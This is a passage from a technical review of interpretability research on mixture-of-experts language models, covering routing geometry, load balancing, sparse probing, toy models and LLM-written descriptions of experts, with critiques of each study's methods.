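The balancing method also affects the geometry. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with one billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with a balancing penalty and one with selection biases. The average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57–0.63 with the penalty and 0.13–0.32 with the biases. They conclude that the penalty erodes specialisation because it pushes every router vector towards every token. But the component that all router vectors share adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. Comparing the vectors after subtracting their average would show how much of the difference between the models affects selection.

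Wang and colleagues reach a related conclusion by a different route. They write each hidden state as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a direction that all tokens share. If $\mu$ favoured some experts, it would favour them for every token and unbalance the load. A router trained only for balance would therefore end up with

$$W_r\,\mu \approx c\,\mathbf{1}$$

so that $\mu$ adds the same amount $c$ to every logit. In gpt-oss-20b, which had a balancing penalty, the router does seem to suppress the shared direction in later layers. Trinity-Mini, which had no such penalty, shows no suppression, but its developers also used a different optimiser and its hidden states don't become more alike with depth, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty.

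In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) tested one version of the idea that experts specialise by geometry, each handling its own region of the space, and found no clear separation in six models. For each expert, they identified the 128 directions in which its tokens vary most. They then divided the distance between two experts' sets of directions by the variation inside a single expert, so a ratio well above 1 would mean clear separation. The median ratio over 18 layers was 0.97, and the highest was 1.06.

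This result is easy to overinterpret. A linear router separates tokens with flat boundaries, and the tokens on either side of a boundary can vary in the same directions. In the invented layer, the router sends A every token whose first coordinate is larger than its second, and sends B the rest. This rule separates the two groups completely even if both vary equally in all three dimensions. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out differences between the groups' average positions.

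They also found that routing is not arbitrary. In all 18 layers, the directions of the experts that ran on a token explained more of its hidden state than those of alternative experts with a similar load. In OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, they then compared each selected expert with the highest-scoring expert that the router did not select, after subtracting what the higher-ranked experts already explained. The selected expert explained more of the remainder in all 39 comparisons. But its lead was smaller than it would have been with a different set of higher-ranked experts, so experts that run together explain much of the same part of the hidden state instead of each explaining a different part.

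Each expert transforms its input differently, so experts with overlapping inputs aren't redundant. Adding the next-ranked expert improved the model's predictions in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. In two of the three OLMoE layers tested, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more damage than replacing the top-ranked one. This is another reason to doubt that top-1 paths capture most of what the experts do. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by building models whose router compares tokens with expert centroids by cosine similarity, so specialisation can be read from the router's matrix.

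## Experts compared with dense networks and with small models whose structure is known

The router's matrix determines how a layer sorts its tokens, but researchers can't tell from the matrix alone whether the resulting experts are easier to interpret than an ordinary feed-forward network, or whether the router divides the work well. To test interpretability, they need a dense network for comparison. They can judge the division only in a case where they already know a good one. Ordinary text isn't such a case, because nobody knows how its tokens should be split among 64 experts.

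How a mixture-of-experts model compares with a dense network depends on which dense network is used. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares a small mixture-of-experts model, with a perplexity of 33.93, against two dense ones. A dense model that does the same amount of computation per token reached 34.49, slightly worse. A dense model with the same total number of parameters reached 29.36, much better, but it does about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token. Researchers studying interpretability must also choose whether to match active or total parameters.

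### k-sparse probing

Herbst and colleagues compared experts with dense layers using k-sparse probing, which measures how few neurons are enough to detect a concept. For the concept "this token is a numeral", it works like this:

1. Collect tokens that are numerals and tokens that aren't, and record the activation $h_j$ of every neuron $j$ on each of them.
2. For each neuron, compute the difference between its average activation on the two groups: $a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{numeral}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{other}]\,\big|$.
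3. Keep the $k$ neurons with the largest differences.
4. Train a linear classifier to recognise numerals from those $k$ activations alone.
5. Test it on new tokens and record the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are numerals) and recall (the share of numerals it flags).

If one neuron does almost as well as 64, the concept is concentrated in that neuron. If the score is poor at $k = 1$ and becomes good only with dozens of neurons, the concept is spread out.

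A neuron with a high score at $k = 1$ may also respond to other things. Suppose it also fires on drug names, which make up one token in 2,000. A sample of 2,500 non-numerals would contain about one drug name, so these responses would hardly affect the score. The score at $k = 1$ can also be misleadingly low, because the third step ranks neurons by raw difference. A noisy neuron with large activations can displace a reliable one with small activations, which makes the concept look more spread out than it is.

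Herbst and colleagues probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX categories, 20 code categories and 10 surface properties, such as containing a capital letter. They collected 5,000 tokens per concept, balanced between the two classes, and held out a quarter for testing. For each concept and each $k$ from 1 to 64, they trained a probe on every dense layer or every expert and reported the best probe. They matched models by active parameters and, where possible, by model family.

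Experts often came close to their best F1 score with a single neuron ($k = 1$), whereas dense layers did much worse with one neuron and improved as $k$ grew. The mixture-of-experts model did better on nearly every concept. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with about the same total number of parameters and seven times as many active ones, so greater total capacity doesn't explain the gap. Mixtral beat its dense counterpart but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose routing is much sparser. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic, and they use this to justify labelling whole experts automatically.

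The contrast between Mixtral and Qwen3 is weak evidence for that conclusion because the two models differ in much more than sparsity. A Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons, while a Qwen3 expert has 768. The models also come from different developers, and only Mixtral ran with 8-bit quantisation, which stores its parameters less precisely.

### Filtering and search

The probes on an expert used only the tokens that the router had sent there. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the router as a coarse filter. The filter may remove the tokens that would show a neuron responding to more than one feature. For example, if a neuron responds to both digits and capital letters, but the router sends capital letters to other experts, the neuron tracks digits perfectly on the tokens its own expert receives. The same neuron in a dense layer would look polysemantic. The filtering makes the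 expert easier to interpret in use, but this improvement comes from the router rather than from the neuron itself.

Filtering can also unbalance the two classes, which inflates F1. A classifier that calls every token a numeral, without looking at any neuron, gets these scores:

| Share of tokens that are numerals | F1 when every token is called a numeral |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.97 |

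The paper doesn't mention rebalancing the classes after filtering. If the researchers didn't rebalance them, picking the best expert would favour experts that receive almost only examples of the concept, and those would score well at $k = 1$ even if their neurons were uninformative.

The search is also uneven. OLMo-1B offers 16 layers to choose from, while OLMoE offers 1,024 experts, each tested on far fewer tokens. Small samples give noisier scores, and the best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. To see how much this could matter, suppose every probe in every model is really 80% accurate, the load is even, and luck is independent from probe to probe. The best score would then come out roughly as follows:

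| Model | Layers or experts searched | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B (dense) | 16 | 1,250 | 82% |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 256 | 313 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

This example is invented, and luck matters less when the true scores are close to 100%. But it produces the same order as the reported results, with dense models at the bottom and the sparsest model at the top, even though all the models in the example have equally clean neurons. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the effect, but Herbst and colleagues describe only one held-out set.

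Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) fix some of this in a later study, *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*. They probed for 20 user preferences, such as a formal or casual style, with about 50,000 tokens per class. They report balanced accuracy, on which a classifier that always answers "yes" scores only 50%. Experts still outperformed dense layers with similar active parameters, including at $k = 1$. However, they too used only routed tokens and chose the best expert by its score on the test set. The effective sample is also smaller than 50,000 tokens per class, because every token in a response gets the label of the preference requested for that response, and each concept draws on only about 100 queries.

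A control experiment could give a dense model the same advantages. For each OLMoE expert, a researcher could take the tokens it received and pick 1,024 random neurons (the width of an OLMoE expert) from a dense OLMo layer. They would train the same probe on those tokens and neurons, then report the best score from the 1,024 runs, one per expert. If the dense scores rose to OLMoE's level, filtering and search would explain the gap. Any gap that remained at $k = 1$ would be much better evidence that OLMoE's neurons are cleaner.

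One could also treat a whole OLMoE layer as one component with 65,536 neurons, set the neurons of unselected experts to zero, and probe it on all 5,000 tokens. That would show whether the layer is more readable than a dense one when the router's choice of experts counts as part of the layer.

### Two models trained on the same text

Off-the-shelf models also differ in their training data. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, avoided this by training a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and a dense model with equal active parameters on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds two models' vectors from one list of features, to compare the models' third layers. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and it belongs mainly to one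 model if its output vector for that model is much longer than the other.

Using the crosscoder, Chaudhari and colleagues found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 mainly in the dense model and 910 mainly in the mixture-of-experts model. They interpret this as fewer but more specialised features in the mixture. However, they also found that the mixture's own features were active more often than the shared ones, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. The "shared" category is also doubtful, because some of its features point in opposite directions in the two models. Nobody has yet checked what the features mean, so the counts alone don't show which model is easier to interpret.

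### A toy model of superposition

In a language model, nobody has a complete list of the concepts, so nobody can count how many of them share a dimension. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, made counting possible by choosing the features themselves. The input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A router chooses experts, and each expert compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and tries to restore it:

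$$\hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\big((W^e)^{\top} W^e x + b^e\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $m$ is smaller than $n$, an expert has to drop some features or store them in superposition. Column $i$ of $W^e$, written $W_i$, is the direction the expert uses for feature $i$, and a column of zeros means the expert ignores that feature. The share of a dimension that the feature gets to itself is

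$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. If a two-dimensional expert stores two features of length 1 at right angles, each has $D_i = 1$. If it stores three at 120 degrees to one another, each has $D_i = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) \approx 0.67$. The expert then holds 1.5 features per dimension, and anything above 1 indicates superposition.

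Chaudhari and colleagues gave a dense model 20 dimensions for 100 features, and divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The dense model had the most superposition but also the lowest reconstruction error at every level of feature sparsity, although the models with more experts came closer to that error. The expert models' higher error in this set-up fits poorly with the abstract's suggestion of more interpretable models "without sacrificing performance".

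They attribute the fall to network sparsity, which is the same ratio as routing sparsity. But the share of active experts hardly changed in this experiment (1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20), while the number and size of the experts changed.

The measure is also ambiguous. It averages over experts and divides by the number of active ones, $k$. This is correct if each expert is weighted by its probability of being selected, since those probabilities add up to $k$. But the paper also describes the weights as average gate weights, which add up to 1. Dividing those by $k$ would shrink the result fivefold for the model with 20 experts and not at all for the one with 4, so some of the trend could come from the formula. The comparison between the dense model and the four-expert model isn't affected, because $k$ is 1 in both.

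A separate experiment varied routing sparsity by comparing models with one, two or three experts, only one of which was active at a time. In the one-expert (dense) model, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance could abruptly change whether the feature was ignored, shared a dimension or had its own. With more experts, these changes became gradual and superposition generally decreased. But total parameters grew with the number of experts while active parameters stayed fixed, so extra capacity could explain part of the change.

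These results also don't predict what a k-sparse probe would find, because Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" for features that don't interfere with one another. Two features can be perpendicular and still each be spread across several neurons, and a single-neuron probe would then do badly on both.

### How initialisation decides what an expert holds

The toy model is more informative about which features end up in which expert. Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each of four experts began with five of 20 features, some more important to the training objective than others. When they assigned the features at random, each expert ended up cleanly representing only the most important feature or features in its set. When they gave the five most important features to one expert, it represented four of them cleanly, while the other experts represented none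 of theirs cleanly. An expert's final role therefore depended heavily on the router's starting weights. The same may be true of language models, since Gopinath and colleagues found that changing the random seed changed which language their experts sorted most strongly.

They also trained 100 models with ordinary random starting weights, each with ten experts and one active at a time. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 represented no feature cleanly, 387 represented one and 152 represented two or more. For the experts with exactly one clean feature, selection depended on what else was in the input:

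| Input | Average selection rate |
|---|---|
| Any input | 9.6% |
| The expert's feature is active, with others | 17.9% |
| The expert's feature is the only one active | 67.2% |

This matters for interpreting counts from ordinary text, where a token usually has many features at once. The researchers know exactly what this expert represents, yet its selection rate only about doubles when that feature appears among others. An expert can therefore be very cleanly specialized even if its selection rate is only modestly above the base rate. Inputs that isolate the feature show the specialization much more clearly, which is a reason to use controlled inputs.

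### A testbed with eight languages

In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) also used a task with a known answer, but with real text instead of invented numbers. They trained small language models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The main model has one layer with 32 experts, four of them active per token, so each language can have four experts of its own.

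Digits, punctuation and many names occur in every language, so it makes little sense to assign them to one. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the language from a single token without context. They treated about half of the tokens as language-specific, choosing those that the classifier got right with the most confidence. Their reference router sends each of these tokens to the four experts reserved for its language and lets the model learn the routing for the rest.

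They then checked whether this assignment is a good one. Routing every token by its language gave the worst prediction loss, while the half-and-half version beat all the learned routers they tested. The half-and-half version is therefore a useful reference, though not necessarily the best possible routing. It is too coarse to show how experts for the same language should divide the work, since all four Thai experts run on every Thai-specific token.

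The main measure, routing purity, is the share of an expert's language-specific tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d\, P(d \mid i)$$

Here $E$ is the number of experts and $P(d \mid i)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that are in language $d$. Purity is 1 if every expert handles a single language. With eight equally common languages, routing that ignored language would score 1/8. Purity alone could reward a model that leaves most of its experts almost idle, so Falke and colleagues also measure utilisation:

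$$\text{utilisation} = \sum_{i=1}^{E} \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{E}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of the load that expert $i$ carries. Utilisation is 1 when the load is even and 0.5 when half of the experts share all of it evenly.

Across 98 training configurations, the amount of text over which the model balanced its load mattered most. When it balanced over one sequence of 8,192 tokens, all in one language, a stronger penalty raised utilisation but lowered purity almost in proportion. This is expected because balancing the load within a Thai sequence means sending Thai to all 32 experts. Balancing over up to 64 sequences allowed both utilisation and purity to be high. The balancing method made little difference when the load was balanced over enough text. Capping the number of tokens an expert could accept and dropping the overflow reduced specialisation and cancelled the benefit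 of balancing over more text.

These results directly support Lasy and colleagues' argument about balancing over small batches. Falke and colleagues add that many public training frameworks balance only over the tokens on one device, often a single sequence. A model's flat selection counts across subjects may therefore partly reflect how its developers set up balancing.

The evidence from larger models is less direct. In models with 9.6 billion parameters trained on a standard data mixture, balancing over more sequences improved prediction with almost no change in utilisation, especially on scientific and mathematical text. Better specialisation is a plausible explanation, but the mixture has no purity score because it has no agreed domains. When the researchers trained the small models on the same mixture, the correlation between prediction loss and a combined score for purity and utilisation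 weakened from −0.80 to −0.28.

Languages with different scripts are also unusually easy to separate. In an eight-layer version, purity was low in the first mixture-of-experts layer and highest in the last. This fits the separation between Hebrew and English that Bar Joseph and colleagues found near the output.

### When a router can learn clusters

The testbed shows that training can find a known division. In *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) prove that it will under certain assumptions. Their data fall into $K$ clusters, and the task is to predict a label, + or −. Each example is a set of vectors called patches. In an example from cluster 1, one patch is $c_1$, which marks the cluster. Another is the signal, $+v_1$ or $-v_1$, whose sign is the label. A third is a decoy, which is another cluster's signal vector with a randomly chosen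 sign, and the rest are noise. All the $c$ and $v$ vectors are perpendicular to one another.

A single network that scores each patch separately and adds up the scores can't solve this task when decoys are as strong as signals. Four kinds of example show why:

| Cluster | Correct label | Patches, leaving out noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | $c_1,\ +v_1,\ -v_2$ |
| 2 | − | $c_2,\ +v_1,\ -v_2$ |
| 1 | − | $c_1,\ -v_1,\ +v_2$ |
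| 2 | + | $c_2,\ -v_1,\ +v_2$ |

The top two rows differ only in the cluster patch, so the network must score $c_1$ higher than $c_2$ to get both right, but it must score $c_2$ higher than $c_1$ to get the bottom two right. It therefore gets at least one of the four rows wrong. These rows make up half of the data, so the error is at least 1/8 however many neurons the network has.

A mixture of experts can avoid this because the router can send the clusters to different experts. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data and dimensions, training almost certainly produces a near-perfect model. Its experts form $K$ groups, each accurate on its own cluster, and the router sends examples to the group that handles their cluster.

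In the proof, the router begins with zero weights and chooses experts almost at random. Meanwhile, each expert becomes good at the cluster whose signal best aligns with its own random starting weights. The router learns to use the cluster patches only after this. As in the toy model, initialisation determines what each expert specialises in. The theorem also assumes one active expert per example, random noise in the routing during training, nonlinear experts, and an update rule that keeps rarely used experts learning at full speed.

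Experiments on such data, with four clusters and eight experts, support this. Dispatch entropy measures how mixed an expert's examples are, from 0 for a single cluster to about 1.39 for an even mixture of four.

| Model | Test accuracy | Dispatch entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Single nonlinear network | 72.7% | – |
| Mixture of linear experts | 95.9% | 1.16 |
| Mixture of nonlinear experts | 99.99% | 0.008 |

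The linear mixture reached 96% accuracy even though its router had barely separated the clusters, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the clusters are cleanly divided among the experts. In one run with perfect accuracy, four experts received one cluster each and the other four received no inputs. A strong balancing penalty would have discouraged that solution.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to predicting continuous quantities and allows the clusters' task directions to be only nearly perpendicular. The tradeoff is that it trains the experts and the router in separate phases, and resets the experts after the router has learned the clusters.

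Neither result covers the usual situation in a language model. Text doesn't divide into separate clusters, since one token can be French, legal and part of a date at once. The theorem by Chen and colleagues also requires more experts than clusters, so that every cluster is likely to have at least one expert that starts out suited to it. In a language model, topics and constructions outnumber the experts, and the theorem doesn't predict which of them will share an expert.

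## Written descriptions of experts, tested on new text

In the toy models and the eight-language testbed, the researchers knew in advance what the experts had to divide up. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary language model, so researchers have to look at the text an expert handles and propose a role for it. Doing this by hand for thousands of experts would take too long, but language models can do most of the work:

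1. Run the mixture-of-experts model over a large corpus and collect passages on which the expert is active.
2. Show some of them to a language model, the explainer, which writes a description of the expert's role.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the scorer, along with passages the explainer never saw. The expert was active on some of these (the positive examples) and not on others (the negative examples).
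4. Have the scorer predict which are which, and compare its answers with the routing log.

A language model can write a plausible description of almost any 20 passages, so the test on unseen text is essential.

Researchers first used this method on neurons and SAE features. Studies differ on what counts as a match. In the "fuzzing" version in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer should accept the passage only if every marked token fits the description. The two main studies of experts are more lenient. Herbst and colleagues ask whether the marked tokens match overall, and Lasy and colleagues accept a single matching token.

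### Describing experts by their largest contributions

Herbst and colleagues took one random 32-token snippet from each document in the Pile until they had two million tokens, or about 62,500 snippets. For each expert, they ranked the snippets by the expert's largest contribution to any token, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$, and kept the top 40. Of these, 20 went to the explainer, 10 went to the scorer as positive examples, and 10 served as negative examples for other experts in the same layer. They showed the explainer which tokens the router had sent to the expert, up to five tokens with the largest contributions, and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each of those, according to the logit lens. The explainer then had to describe the expert's role in 3 to 12 words. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both the explainer and the scorer.

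They labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 1,100 experts in total. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The labels fell into four roles:

| Role | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Morphological | OLMoE layer 1, expert 57 | Runs on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes word pieces such as "iaz" and "endar" |
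| Syntactic | ERNIE layer 15, expert 0 | Runs on "and" in "boots and the like" and promotes "like" and "alike" |
| Semantic | OLMoE layer 4, expert 3 | Runs in patents and legal documents and promotes "patents" and "inventor" |
| Operational | OLMoE layer 15, expert 17 | Runs inside LaTeX formulas and promotes closing braces |

Some labels are narrower still, such as the one for expert 12 in layer 44 of Qwen3, which handles Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Herbst and colleagues describe a loose progression from early layers to late ones, starting with word pieces, then syntax, then domain knowledge, then formatting. Their examples don't quite follow this order, since the patent expert is a quarter of the way through its model and the syntactic expert is just past the middle of its model.

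They also link Qwen3's high scores to its sparse routing and ERNIE's lower, more variable scores to denser routing. But by their own figures, ERNIE runs 6 of 66 experts (0.09) and OLMoE runs 8 of 64 (0.125), so OLMoE has the densest routing of the three. A comparison of three models from different developers also couldn't establish such a trend.

### How good is a score of 0.8?

Let $TP$ be the number of active passages the scorer flags, $FP$ the number of inactive passages it flags by mistake, and $FN$ the number of active passages it misses. Then

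$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

With 10 positive and 10 negative examples, a label that fits all the positives and half of the negatives scores 20/(20 + 5) = 0.8. So a label can score 0.8 even if it also fits many of the other experts in its layer.

Many of the published labels seem to fit other experts in the same layer too. In layer 1 of OLMoE, the label for expert 7 describes mid-word tokens in proper nouns, specialised terminology and technical abbreviations, and the label for expert 8 describes mid-word tokens in proper nouns, technical terms and complex identifiers. Both may be accurate, but they don't distinguish the two experts. A quick check would be to score each expert's examples with the label of another expert from the same layer. If the scores hardly fell, the labels would be describing the layer rather than its individual experts.

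Herbst and colleagues also examined five labels that failed. Four were instead too narrow, with recall of 0.3 or lower even on the expert's strongest examples. Expert 10 in layer 15 of OLMoE, for instance, promotes verbs of all kinds after words like "can" and "to". The explainer labeled it as promoting verbs of achievement, based on examples such as "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail". The scorer then rejected "pull", "do" and "call", and recall was only 0.1.

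Even a label with a high score can give the wrong reason for an expert's activity. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 of OLMoE is "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert responds to recurring letter patterns, such as "iy", "az" and "awa", rather than to what the names refer to. One of its strongest examples comes from the website name GuruFocus. Controlled inputs could reveal the mistake, for example by comparing the expert's activity on invented brand names that contain the letter patterns with its activity on real Asian names that don't. More held-out text from the same corpus wouldn't reveal it, because most words with those spellings are Asian or African names.

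### The trigger-target test

Herbst and colleagues also tested labels on new text. They picked 30 OLMoE experts at random, ten each from layers 4, 9 and 14, had Gemini write 20 prompts for each from its label alone, and then checked the prompts by hand. Each prompt has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the "the" before "room", and the target is "room". One prompt for the expert on role-playing games ends with "add your Strength", and the target is "modifier".

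They ranked the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution, which measures how much an expert's output at the trigger adds to the logit of the target word $t$:

$$A_i = \text{LN}_{\text{linear}}\big(g_i\,E_i(x)\big)^{\top}\,W_U[:,t]$$

$\text{LN}_{\text{linear}}$ is a linear approximation of the model's final normalisation, and $W_U[:,t]$ is the target's column of the unembedding matrix. On most of the matched prompts, the labelled expert ranked first or in the top eight. On control prompts, which Gemini had written for other experts in the same layer, the labelled expert didn't run in 80% of cases.

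OLMoE runs eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit even slightly ranks in the top eight. Ranking first is better evidence, because only one expert can.

The 80% figure should also be compared with a base rate. An average OLMoE expert is idle on 87.5% of tokens, so being idle on 80% of the control prompts is roughly what one would expect whatever the prompts were about. The same experts ran consistently on the matched prompts, and this contrast shows that the labels predict routing on new sentences.

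A label can pass this test and still be incomplete. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare 18 ways of scoring written descriptions and warn that tests on newly generated inputs favour descriptions that are too specific. Suppose the role-playing expert also handled tax law and Dutch surnames. All 20 of its role-playing prompts could still succeed, because a model writes the prompts from the label, which mentions neither topic.

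Herbst and colleagues call this test "causal attribution", but they ran the model once with every expert in place and divided up the logit it produced, without intervening on the model. An intervention would change or remove an expert's output and then run the rest of the model again, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose an expert adds 2.0 to the logit of "room" and a later layer adds 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Without the expert, the later layer receives a different input and might add 2.0 instead of 0.5. The expert's attribution is 2.0, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5. Removing an expert can also lower the logit by more than its attribution, because attribution leaves out the expert's effect on later layers.

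Attribution to a single word also ignores the expert's effect on other words. An expert that adds 2.0 to every word's logit gets a high score for "room" but doesn't change the prediction. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them with ablations, which switch a component off.

### Describing experts by the features that select them

Lasy and colleagues began with a different expectation, the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Each expert has to handle several narrow categories of text, such as anatomy or chess notation, which they call micro-domains. They expected the micro-domains that share an expert to be mostly unrelated. Under the alternative, the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert, so a medical expert would handle anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

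One argument given for the second hypothesis applies the idea of superposition to whole experts. Anatomy and diseases often occur together, so an expert handling both would have to keep them apart, whereas anatomy and chess notation rarely occur together. The other is the argument about load balancing over small batches.

If an expert does serve an unrelated collection, its strongest examples may all come from one part of it. RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues developed, therefore looks for the separate parts before writing a description. It uses an SAE to find features that help to get the expert selected. The starting point is the routing margin,

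$$m_i = h_i - \tau_i$$

where $h_i$ is the expert's router logit and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts, which it has to beat. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and two active experts, B has a margin of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and C has a margin of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The estimated contribution of feature $f$ to the margin is

$$c_{if} = z_f\; d_f^{\top}\,\nabla_x m_i$$

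Here $z_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is its direction in the residual stream, and the gradient $\nabla_x m_i$ is the margin's sensitivity to each dimension. If a feature contributes 0.8 to B's margin, removing it would lower the margin to about −0.3, and C would run instead of B.

The method then compares the feature's average contribution on tokens where the expert runs with its average on tokens where it doesn't, counting negative contributions as zero:

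$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \in \mathcal{T}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \notin \mathcal{T}\big]$$

Each feature can belong to only one expert, and each expert keeps its 45 highest-scoring features. For each feature, the explainer (Claude Sonnet 5) gets passages where the feature is active, including some where the expert runs and some where it doesn't. Comparing them helps the explainer work out what else the router's choice depends on. It then writes one description covering all the features, merging those that show the same pattern.

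The description of expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), electronic components ("diode", "resistor"), the ends of brand names, and technical writing in general, including code, formulas and legal citations. The first two categories have little in common, and the last is so broad that it would match a large part of the Pile by itself.

### Results of RouterInterp

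The scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged 100 passages for each expert. In 15 of them, the expert ran on at least one token, and the tokens it ran on were highlighted. In the other 85, it never ran, and a similar number of random tokens were highlighted. The scorer rated how well at least one highlighted token fitted the description, from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 or more counted as a prediction that the expert was active.

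| Method | Mean F1, gpt-oss-20b | Mean F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Pipeline of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Token lists | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The token lists use no language model. Each list contains the 100 tokens that most often reach an expert, and the method predicts that the expert is active if any highlighted token is on its list. RouterInterp scored about 65% higher than these lists on gpt-oss-20b, although Lasy and colleagues report a 57% gain in their conference abstract.

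The paper credits SAE features for the improvement, but on gpt-oss-20b more than half of it came from the explainer, a language model. Without an SAE, the mean score was already 0.42, whether the explainer summarised frequent pairs of tokens or read whole passages on which the expert ran. SAE features added another 0.08.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the pipeline of Herbst and colleagues. Their labels have at most 12 words, while a RouterInterp description can list a dozen unrelated patterns, and RouterInterp's score rose as Lasy and colleagues allowed more features, which made the descriptions longer. The scorer is also told that a description may contain many unrelated patterns. More importantly, the short labels describe the passages on which an expert contributes most, but this test is about when the router selects it. On OLMoE, 19% of those labels scored exactly zero because they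 were too narrow. A short label may therefore describe an expert's peak activity well even though it is a poor guide to the expert's routing in general.

A small human check supports using a language model as the scorer. Two people and the scorer judged the same 150 examples from one layer of gpt-oss-20b. The people agreed with each other on 81% of the examples and with the scorer on 86%. Their disagreement with each other on the other 19% also shows how vague the descriptions can be.

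### Class balance

At first sight, scores above 0.8 from one study and 0.49 from the other suggest that RouterInterp is much worse. But the two studies used different proportions of positive examples, which matters for F1 here as it did for the numeral probes. A scorer that answers "active" every time never misses an active passage, so $FN = 0$:

$$\text{10 active, 10 inactive:}\quad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 10} \approx 0.67$$

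$$\text{15 active, 85 inactive:}\quad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 15}{2 \times 15 + 85} \approx 0.26$$

A score of 0.8 on the first test is therefore 0.13 above a scorer that does nothing, and 0.49 on the second is 0.23 above it. The token lists on gpt-oss-20b score only 0.04 higher than that scorer.

It is possible to estimate how RouterInterp would do on a balanced test. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, its precision was 0.47 and its recall 0.64. The scorer therefore flagged about 9.6 of the 15 active passages, along with about 10.8 of the 85 inactive ones, or 13%. If those two rates stayed the same with 10 passages of each kind, the scorer would flag 6.4 active passages and 1.3 inactive ones, for an F1 of 0.72. The same calculation works for the two versions without an SAE:

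| What the explainer saw | Active passages flagged | Inactive passages flagged | F1 with 15 and 85 | F1 with 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of tokens | 59% | 16% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Whole passages | 81% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Passages grouped by SAE feature (RouterInterp) | 64% | 13% | 0.54 | 0.72 |

These figures are rough because they are calculated from precision and recall averaged over experts, which is also why the values for 15 and 85 are higher than the reported means of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.50. But the order does change. Descriptions written from whole passages, which are broad, come last when most passages are inactive and first when the classes are balanced. A balanced test penalises broad descriptions less because it includes few inactive passages on which they could be wrong.

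An average OLMoE expert runs on one token in eight. If those tokens were scattered at random, 98.6% of 32-token snippets would contain at least one, and the 40 snippets that Herbst and colleagues keep for an expert would be fewer than one in a thousand of those on which it runs. Both the explainer and the scorer draw their positive examples from these 40, so a label can get a perfect score while leaving out nearly everything the expert does in other snippets.

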